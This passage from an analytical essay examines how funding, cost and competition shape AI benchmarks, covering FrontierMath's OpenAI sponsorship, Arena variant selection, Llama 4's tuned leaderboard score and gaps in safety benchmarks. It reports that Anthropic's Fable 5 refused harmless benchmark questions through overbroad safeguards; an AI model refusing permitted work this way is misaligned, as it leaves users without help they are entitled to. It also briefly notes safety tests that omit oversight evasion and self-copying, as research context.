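Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Several commenters thought a promise not to train on the problems didn't address the main danger. A lab that has its own copy of a hard test can run it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever design changes raise the score. The problems then help it build a stronger model even if it never trains on them. If Epoch AI had kept the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned far less from them. Some commenters believed that contributors had wanted to help warn the world about dangerous capabilities, and had instead given a lab a better test to optimize its models for. Another commenter accepted that this could happen but thought the value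 of informing the public outweighed the small acceleration in AI progress it might cause.

People also disagreed about whether a written promise would be any better. One contributor doubted it, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and researchers sometimes train on test data without noticing. Someone else replied that breaking a written agreement would at least expose OpenAI to legal trouble if an employee reported the breach.

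None of this shows that OpenAI inflated o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set. Besiroglu had written as though that set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch AI was still developing it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and objected that OpenAI would own even the holdout questions. A lab that has the questions could prepare for them even if the solutions are withheld.

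Epoch AI's later results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems (180, against Epoch AI's 290). These plausible explanations make it hard to tell from the scores whether access to the problems helped OpenAI.

### What changed afterwards

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. It now discloses on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI has since commissioned a harder set of problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

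Epoch AI found serious errors in the benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Keeping problems secret protects them from contamination, but it also means few outsiders can spot mistakes. That would be true whoever funded the benchmark, though OpenAI's contract restricted access further by giving the company a say over who else could see the problems.

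Epoch AI's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, supported the work with a grant, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI is the sole owner.

Epoch AI sells access to these verifiers to anyone, but its *About FrontierMath* says that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Epoch AI now controls its benchmark, and OpenAI remains a customer with no special rights. Even so, if sales became a large part of Epoch AI's income, it would have a reason to choose problems that labs want to work on.

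### What it costs to run a test

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the cost of testing AI agents. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

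At $300 each, 68 attempts cost about $20,000 per model. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's real bill was higher. They had used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Astra's failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each, and with more than 60 of them the total must have passed $35,000.

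Epoch AI also made extra attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Including these, the computing came to over $220,000 and Astra solved five problems:

| Problem number | Attempts that solved it | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Three of the five problems cost more than $300 to solve even at their cheapest. Astra solved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because its true cost was $405. A tester with $20,000 would therefore report that Astra can solve two of these problems, and a tester with $220,000 would report five. Results also depend on luck. An agent with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail a single attempt two times out of three, but three independent attempts will produce a solution about 70% of the time.

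An ordinary research grant doesn't buy many runs like these. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* lists a $70,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Epoch AI in March 2025. It was for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on some FrontierMath problems, and for work to make sure the tests captured models' full abilities. The same sum would pay for three runs of the Erdős benchmark at the planned price, or about a third of all the attempts with Astra.

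These costs are for an extreme test, and a multiple-choice exam is far cheaper. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, which may be modest for an important open problem. A lab that spends this money may get new mathematics and a lot of publicity, while a university group that tests someone else's model gets material for a paper.

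### Cheap marking favours certain questions

Cost also affects what kinds of questions a benchmark includes, because someone or something has to mark the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose. Each solution had two or three referees, who considered its novelty and clarity as well as its correctness. They could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. The organisers would need to repeat this work for every new model.

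A computer can check a Lean proof at little cost, but the agent has to do extra work to translate its argument into Lean. After an OpenAI model settled a well-known question of Erdős's in an 18-page proof, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a result that Lean's library didn't contain. An agent might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes the translation.

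The verifiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems also restrict the choice of questions, because they can check a specific object, such as a graph with some unusual property, but not a general proof. Epoch AI says this tilts the benchmark towards number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and leaves out very many important questions. Even a builder who didn't care about reputation would be under pressure to prefer problems that a machine can mark.

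Daniel and colleagues, who proposed the website for Latin American benchmarks, think expertise is a bigger obstacle than money. They argue that extra funding won't help while subject experts lack the machine learning, statistical and software skills to build tests themselves. FrontierMath suggests that funding can help, at least for an organisation that can hire people, because Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write problems and had its own staff turn them into a working test. Daniel and colleagues also leave open who should pay to rerun a benchmark as new models appear, a cost that recurs for as long as people use the test.

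### Branford and Kraft's case against the benchmark race

If competing costs more each year, recognition may go increasingly to those who can pay. Branford and Kraft argue that this is happening, and that it is unjust as well as unfortunate. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that ordinary social arrangements could oppress people without anyone intending it. They find four of her five kinds of oppression in AI benchmarking:

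- **Exploitation.** Many researchers work to improve scores on a few tests. Well-funded companies are best placed to turn the resulting advances into products and influence.
- **Marginalisation.** Groups that can't afford to compete drop out of view, as do those working on languages that the popular tests ignore.
- **Powerlessness.** Skilled researchers can take part but have little say over what counts as success, and refusing to compete can damage their careers.
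- **Cultural imperialism.** Tests that reflect mostly Western knowledge and priorities pass for neutral measures of ability.

Branford and Kraft consider benchmarking an avoidable structural injustice, the philosopher Maeve McKeown's term for one that powerful people or organisations could change but don't. They argue that the richest labs benefit from the present arrangement and have the power to alter it, though they don't claim that labs designed it to harm anyone.

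This is a normative argument with no new data. Its factual premises come from other studies, some of which support only part of it. For example, Branford and Kraft cite Koch and colleagues' finding that a few elite institutions make the most-used datasets. But that finding is about who builds tests, and the institutions include universities, so it doesn't show that companies are gaining a growing share of the prestige. Testing that would require tracking how often academic groups hold top scores, and how much attention those scores bring them, as the cost of competing rises.

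Shared tests can also help small groups. AlexNet's builders won by a margin too large for better-known rivals to dismiss, while a researcher outside Minsky's circle had no score to cite. If conferences stopped considering scores, reviewers might well rely more on authors' names, as the committee that first rejected Lord Rayleigh's paper did.

This reply was stronger when a university could afford to build a competitive system. A small group can't train a rival to GPT-6 Astra, but it can design a better harness for an existing model, show that a popular test is faulty, or earn credit by building its own test. Leaderboards could help by ranking systems under a fixed budget, as the Erdős benchmark does, so that methods get credit for being cheap. Even with a limit of $300 per problem, however, the total bill is $20,000.

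Branford and Kraft anticipate the objection that some research is simply expensive. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because current benchmarks define progress in a way that requires huge resources. That may be a fair criticism of some leaderboards, but it doesn't apply to the Erdős problems. Mathematicians had wanted answers to many of them for decades before AI benchmarks existed, and answering five still cost over $220,000 in computing.

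I'd expect the word "avoidable" to be the weakest part of the argument for any single lab.

A company that stopped reporting popular scores could lose customers to one that kept reporting them, so change may require the leading labs to act together. Branford and Kraft accept that collective action is necessary. They want regulators to provide forums where people affected by AI systems can debate and challenge how those systems are tested. They also want more tests designed for particular local uses. These changes would give more people a say, but many local tests would probably cost more in total than one shared test, and somebody would have to fund them.

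### When does money change what people measure?

Money and reputation are hard to separate because each helps an organization gain the other, as in Latour and Woolgar's cycle of credibility. Epoch AI's reputation presumably helped it attract mathematicians and a sponsor, and the sponsor's money then paid for a benchmark that made Epoch AI better known.

A grant changes a group's aims if the group would otherwise have measured something else. If the group would have built the same test anyway, only later or on a smaller scale, the grant has just sped up or expanded the work. Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it could show which happened. If the unfunded applicants still built what they had proposed, the money mattered little to the direction of their work. If they went back to other subjects, the funder's call had probably drawn them to the topic.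 Even then, the winners might have been attracted by the grant's prestige as well as the money.

OpenAI's contract looks mostly like the second kind of funding, since Epoch AI had already wanted a hard mathematics test and looked for a funder. The contract had more effect on who owned the problems and who could see them. The pilot may have influenced their difficulty more than the contract did. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had advised on the pilot, claimed to have recommended research-level mathematics when the plan was to use problems like those in the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

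Open Philanthropy's grant is more likely to have changed what got measured. A tournament for human mathematicians doesn't give any AI developer a record score, so competition on leaderboards gives people little reason to organise one. But it does help readers interpret the models' scores, which suited a funder concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Epoch AI may also have wanted the comparison with humans, but its benchmark could have been popular without it.

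Payment can also determine which models get tested, and when. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results however the model performs. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, so the payment didn't get xAI a high score. The schedule may even have lowered the score, because connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems and Epoch AI, short of time, generally marked them wrong instead of retrying.

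## Why do commercial labs report the capability benchmarks they report?

A commercial lab usually launches a model with a table that compares its benchmark scores with those of rival models. The lab chooses the tests, the rivals and the settings, and decides which score appears in the first paragraph of the announcement. No reviewer checks these choices before publication, whereas a conference paper would go through review. The readers include customers, investors and journalists, few of whom could rerun the tests.

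### Which tests recur

For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) started with the release reports of five models from March and April 2026. Two were American (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and three were Chinese (Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7). They listed every benchmark in the main capability tables, merged different names for the same test, and kept the tests that at least two reports named. Then they removed duplicates and tests outside their scope. They reasoned that a test several developers chose independently must be important evidence of capability.

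Labs may not choose benchmarks independently. Once one lab reports a test, readers will wonder why a rival doesn't, so the rival has a reason to report it whatever it thinks of the test.

The audit also gives a rough check on the benchmarks' merit. An AI agent read each task and flagged a major fault if even an expert couldn't tell from the instructions what would pass. When people checked 56 of these flags, they fully agreed with 73%. The agent flagged 137 of 500 tasks from Humanity's Last Exam and 80 of 220 from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. It flagged only 5 of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 and none of 60 from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Labs that wanted the tests with the fewest faults would be unlikely to choose Humanity's Last Exam, but a test with few faults can still be useless to them if it is too easy, as AIME now is for leading models.

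Releases from the autumn of 2026 mix shared and one-off tests in a similar way. The table below covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. "Yes" means the test featured in the launch text or press reports of the launch. A dash means it did not, though the lab may still have reported the test in its full tables, which are longer.

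| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Fable and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | business workflows | yes | yes | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research by agents | yes | yes | – |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | yes | yes | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | hard academic questions | yes | yes | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | professional assignments | yes | – | yes |
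| FrontierCode 2.0 | programming | – | yes | yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | puzzle games | yes | – | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | yes | – | – |
| RoboDojo | controlling a simulated robot | – | yes | – |
| CVE Rediscovery (Anthropic's own) | finding known security flaws | – | yes | – |
| GDPval v2 and LifeVal (OpenAI's own) | professional and everyday tasks | – | – | yes |

Benchmarks that share a name can be different tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, while TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. Because the versions differ, we can't tell from these scores which model uses a computer better.

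Anthropic's largest lead came on a robotics test that OpenAI hadn't highlighted. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the test, RoboDojo, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Its lead on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, was smaller, at 69.9% to 65.5%. But on Artificial Analysis' own robotics test, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's newer model may be better with robots than its old one, but a lab that wants to advertise its robotics skills can still pick the test that suits it.

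Labs can pick between overall rankings too. In November, three labs could each claim to lead:

- **Anthropic** led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which both it and Google cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60.
- **Google** led Arena's main board, based on users' votes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Fable 5.2 eighth with 1502.
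- **OpenAI** led on value for money. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on both score and cost per task.

These rankings measure different things, so none of the claims has to be false.

### Do tests vanish when a rival leads?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by checking 500 tasks from SWE-bench, and for a time almost every lab reported it. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

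OpenAI was behind Anthropic on the benchmark, as a cynic could point out. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 a month later. But that gap is only four or five tasks, and OpenAI had built the test and had its own name attached to it. Wang and colleagues' audit also supports OpenAI's complaint. Their agent flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples, without reading OpenAI's post. When they removed all the flagged tasks, models' average performance rose by 9.9%.

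Faults in SWE-bench Verified can't fully explain why OpenAI stopped reporting it, since OpenAI went on reporting Humanity's Last Exam. When the agent read only the task files, it found major faults in 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, far fewer than in Humanity's Last Exam. Its count is lower than OpenAI's partly because reading the files misses faults that appear only when a program runs. Contamination and the lack of room for improvement probably mattered more than faults in OpenAI's decision.

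Not all other labs followed OpenAI. At least two of the five release reports must have named SWE-bench Verified, because it was in the audit and wasn't a NeurIPS 2025 paper, and all five came out after OpenAI's announcement. This is a small version of the test that Whitley's theory suggested, which is whether others keep a benchmark after a prominent member of the field stops respecting it. These labs kept it, which favours comparability over fashion as an explanation. However, two months is a short time, and a lab may not want a competitor to choose its tests.

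OpenAI had meanwhile begun to report SWE-Bench Pro, but dropped it too later in 2026. The competitive motive looks stronger here, because OpenAI had more to gain by dropping SWE-Bench Pro than by dropping almost any other test. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a score of 80.3% and OpenAI's model 58.6%. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the two companies' models were only two points apart, at 161 and 159.

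The faults in SWE-Bench Pro were real, though, as the later repair by Dan and colleagues showed. FrontierMath is a partial comparison, because OpenAI did well on it and it also turned out to contain many errors. OpenAI kept reporting it after Epoch AI corrected the errors. If OpenAI treated the two benchmarks alike, it would also return to the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2. Refusing would suggest that the faults weren't its only reason for dropping the benchmark, although V2 scores are now so close to 100% that a lab might reasonably find it uninformative.

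Labs also sometimes report benchmarks on which a competitor beats them, though they could leave those results out. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra showed the model behind Anthropic's on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 showed Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

### What a good score brings

Commercial labs choose benchmarks partly for their customers, who want to know what a model can do and what it costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carries the slogan "A new standard for professional work" and promises better results with fewer of the output tokens that customers pay for. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes tests on spreadsheets and legal work. In the spreadsheet test, Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. This consistency matters to a company that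 has to rely on the answers, whereas a high average is usually enough to set an academic record.

Commercial labs also give cost more space than most academic comparisons do. OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. Academics want such figures too. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said leaderboards should show cost. But a cheaper model helps a lab win sales, whereas a university group that publishes a cheap method mostly gains citations.

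Scores may not influence buyers very directly. One interviewee in Sadeghi and colleagues' study said that 90% of their use of models followed other people's recommendations, and another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first to catch on among coworkers. High scores could still matter if they influence the people who make recommendations.

**Investors.** Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 shortly before it expected to sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times presented the scores as welcome momentum. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 soon afterwards, less than a month after the previous version. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI claimed a substantial lead over existing models and did especially well on GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI had built itself. OpenAI executive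 Fidji Simo denied that the code red directly caused the launch. These press reports show what journalists thought the scores were for, but they are only weak evidence of how investors used them.

Competition also makes any lead brief. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year to that point. Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra eight days later. A lab therefore has good reason to prefer tests on which its latest model shows a visible gain, since a test on which the previous model already scored 99% leaves almost no improvement to advertise.

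Companies can use scientific recognition to hire people. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had received several job offers at once. He compared offers made to the same person to hold ability constant, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered roughly a fifth less pay, so biologists who accepted those offers were in effect giving up salary to stay known among their colleagues.

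AI labs now keep many of their methods secret, so they can offer researchers less of the outside recognition that comes from publishing. A record benchmark score partly makes up for this, because researchers can tell outsiders that they worked on the model that set it. But it does less for them than a paper would, since the credit goes to the company and nobody outside can see who did what. Stern's study predates these labs and doesn't cover benchmarks, but it shows that outside recognition can be worth money to an employer. It is therefore plausible that labs consider recruits when they publish a score.

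Some results that labs publish have few obvious buyers but may improve a lab's standing among its peers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and wrote a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* adds that the work on the proof took 1,000 copies of the model working together, and that an earlier attempt had taken 11 days. Mathematicians and rival researchers can appreciate that, but so can a bank that wants many agents to complete a long task without supervision, so even the most academic-looking result may be partly a sales pitch.

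### Choosing the conditions

A lab can also choose the conditions of a test. OpenAI's opening paragraph reported GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 from a second harness, rather than its 62.7% score from ARC Prize's Standard harness.

OpenAI said it preferred the second harness because it resembles what customers use. But OpenAI would have made the same choice if it wanted the highest score. To separate the two motives, we would need a case where the product-like harness gave the lower score. If OpenAI still put that score first, its explanation would be much more convincing.

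Anthropic's Fable 5 raised a similar question about refusals. Its safeguards sometimes block harmless questions, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can then answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but still got the highest score recorded at the time, 53%, because Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. Fable 5 also came first on the Artificial Analysis index with this fallback. Its standing fell considerably when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The combined score fairly describes the product for customers who have the fallback switched on, since they get Opus 4.8's answers too, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5 alone.

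Different settings can affect a comparison even when both models take the same test. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost. IBTimes UK notes that Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra at "xhigh", which is below its maximum. Fable's setting favored it on score, because it allowed the most reasoning, but hurt it on cost, because customers pay for that reasoning. The cost gap would probably have been smaller if OpenAI had used a cheaper setting for Fable.

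Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard left out nine where a fallback model had replaced Fable. Counting those nine as zeros would have lowered Fable's average by about 7% of its value. But if Fable would have done well on them, leaving them out lowered its average. The published lead doesn't show whether the exclusion helped or hurt Fable.

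### Choosing the best of many variants

A lab can also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, examined this practice on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The study drew on about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Providers could withdraw results they disliked, and most readers of the leaderboard didn't know about the private tests.

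This raises scores even when none of the variants is better than the others. Suppose a lab tests several variants that all have a true rating of 1500. Each measured rating is based on a sample of users' votes, so it differs from the true rating by chance, with a standard error of 10 points. A single variant would average 1500, but the higher of two would average about 1506, because the lab discards the lower score. The highest of ten would average about 1515, since the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The highest of 27 would average about 1520.

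A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. In IT之家's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes and a margin of ±10 points. If that is a 95% interval, as is usual, the standard error was about 5, and it would have been 10 with roughly 1,100 votes. Fifteen points separated first place from fourth in that table, so picking the luckiest of ten variants could move a model from fourth to first. The difference would be hard to notice in practice, because Arena's rating formula implies that a model 15 points ahead should win only about 52% of votes against the other.

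New votes reduce the error. If the operator discards the private votes and starts again, the expected excess disappears. If it keeps them, the excess falls in proportion to their share of the total, from 15 points to about 7.5 once the model has collected as many new votes as private ones. The problem is worst at launch, when a model has few votes and the press is paying the most attention.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which ended up 17 points apart.

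Its second complaint was that Arena gave the biggest companies more data, by showing their models to users more often and sharing votes and questions with them. The paper estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a small model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Cohere had an interest in these findings because it competes with the companies it criticised and had done less private testing, but that doesn't change the statistical advantage of picking the best of ten results.

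Arena's operators rejected much of this. They said any provider could submit as many models as it liked, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more. They published a score only for a model the public could use, and that model kept collecting votes after release. They also disputed a simulation in which all the variants were equally good, because real variants differ and the highest score then partly reflects a better model. They compared this to basketball, where the league's best shooter isn't just the luckiest of many average ones. They pointed out that the gain from training on the data was measured on a fixed set of questions, not on the live leaderboard.

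The operators are right that choosing among different variants can find a better model. But as long as ratings contain error, the highest rating will tend to be too high, though by less than 15 points if one variant is clearly better than the rest.

### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena's leaderboard, which put it in second place. Meta released a different version for download, and that version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

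A fall of thirty places is much too large for the selection effect to explain. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis, which voters apparently liked. A note in Meta's announcement mentioned the tuning, but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download.

Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy didn't match what Arena expected from providers, and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. It added the public version to the ranking and changed its policies to require fairer and more reproducible evaluations. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared a few weeks later, Arena accepted that it should change how often it showed each model to users. It refused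 to publish scores for unreleased models, saying that outsiders couldn't check them.

Meta denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test data. Yann LeCun, who was then its chief AI scientist and has since left, later said in an interview cited by Branford and Kraft that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He hadn't led the Llama 4 team and had fallen out with the company over its direction, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account agrees with what Arena had found on its own leaderboard.

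The rule changes don't solve every problem with votes. Sadeghi and colleagues cite one study showing that organised voters can manipulate a voting leaderboard and another in which removing a tiny fraction of votes changed the top model. All eight of their interviewees still preferred voting leaderboards to fixed benchmarks. Providers therefore have a strong reason to want a high place on these leaderboards, even when their audience is academics who say they distrust rankings.

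### Tests that stay private

Labs run many more tests than they report. Branford and Kraft draw on a distinction between evaluations that guide development, those that help someone select a model, those that check whether a model is ready for use, and those that contribute to research. A development test, such as checking whether a new version still formats spreadsheets correctly, has to be quick and show engineers what went wrong. The result would mean little to outsiders, and publishing the questions would make them useless for later models.

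Customers have their own private tests. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes an executive at the trading firm Jane Street, who says the model beat all others on the firm's coding tests and improved on its "trading intuition evaluations". Jane Street gives no score and doesn't describe the questions. A trading firm would be foolish to publish them, because they could show competitors how it thinks about markets. OpenAI therefore gets an endorsement from a demanding customer that readers can't check.

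Some of the tests that labs report are partly private. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test based on consulting, finance and design projects. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, compared with 78.3% for its predecessor. A lab can design such a test around its product and keep the questions out of training data. But outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, and they usually can't run rival models on them. These scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a model from the same lab.

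A list of private tests could also reveal a lab's plans. If a lab began to score its models on tax returns or drug trials, rivals could guess what it meant to sell next, and low scores would show them where it was weak. When OpenAI disclosed the consulting and finance projects in GDPval v2, the model was already on sale. We can't measure how much of this secrecy there is, because labs don't list what they withhold. Convenience and ordinary commercial caution seem enough to explain most of it.

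### Does candour pay?

A table in which a lab wins every row makes readers suspicious, and an occasional loss can make the other rows more believable. This may help explain why the two labs published results that showed them behind. Both Hindustan Times and TecAdmin reported Anthropic's second place on AutomationBench, and neither treated it as an embarrassment. TecAdmin wrote that the model "doesn't win everything" but still described it as a step above Anthropic's previous best on almost everything the company had tested.

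A lab may also lose very little by reporting a benchmark on which it trails, because the result would come out anyway. Artificial Analysis publishes results for all the leading models on some of the same tests, and Google could advertise its lead on AutomationBench whether or not Anthropic reported it. When everyone can look up the number, a lab that leaves it out keeps one bad row out of its own table but may be accused of hiding something.

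Where a lab reports a losing score also matters. OpenAI's launch text for GPT-6 Astra opened with the model's near-perfect scores and listed its result on Humanity's Last Exam further down in the table, where only careful readers would find it.

Meta's experience suggests that getting caught reporting a misleading score can have serious consequences for a lab. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4, and Meta went on to build a new AI team and a new family of models called Muse. The misleading score wasn't the only cause, because the model itself was also disappointing. The damage to Meta's standing on the leaderboard didn't last. In late November 2026, its Muse Wonder was fourth on Arena's main board with 1512 points, level with a new model from Google.

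## Which safety evaluations win recognition, and do they measure safety?

Researchers build far more safety tests than developers use. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, found that academics had made most of them. Developers ran only a small fraction of these datasets when they released a model, and they didn't agree on which ones. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the review found that about 46% of its safety benchmarks came out in 2023, and another 15 datasets in the first two months of 2024.

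### Crowded topics and neglected ones

Chu and colleagues, who compared citations with authors' fame, looked for every benchmark on three safety topics between ChatGPT's release and November 2024. They found 13 on hallucination, 12 on jailbreaks and 6 on prompt injection. Their sample of other papers included 246 on jailbreaks, 103 on hallucination and 33 on prompt injection. That is about 20 papers per benchmark for jailbreaks and fewer than six for prompt injection, so a jailbreak benchmark had many more potential users. However, the papers came from curated reading lists, and the curators may favour jailbreak papers.

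A wider survey, by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, covers 210 benchmarks. It sorts them by how well people understand the risk, which cuts across topics:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | toxic language, a fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | a search for new kinds of jailbreak |
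| Understood in other research but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | herd behaviour in groups of AI agents |

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because nobody can write a fixed test for a danger that nobody has thought of, but that reason doesn't apply to the third row. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks once they learned nothing new from further ones, so their counts are incomplete and only roughly represent the field.

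The most widely quoted tests have a different gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked at which benchmarks five big developers reported. All five used MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. Only two used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and only two used BBQ, a test of social bias. It then used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the risks listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, which leaves about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

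Five of the six benchmarks were ones that developers already reported, mostly as tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam. Unsurprisingly, a general-knowledge exam contains nothing about escaping oversight. The finding shows that a regulator can't rely on the best-known tests for evidence about loss of control, though other benchmarks may test for it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found 40 benchmarks from the three years to March 2026 that test the safety of AI agents. Most safety benchmarks still don't involve agents. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 143 of the 210 give the model one prompt and judge one answer, so they can't detect an agent that behaves safely at first but unsafely an hour later.

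### Tests that suit a contest

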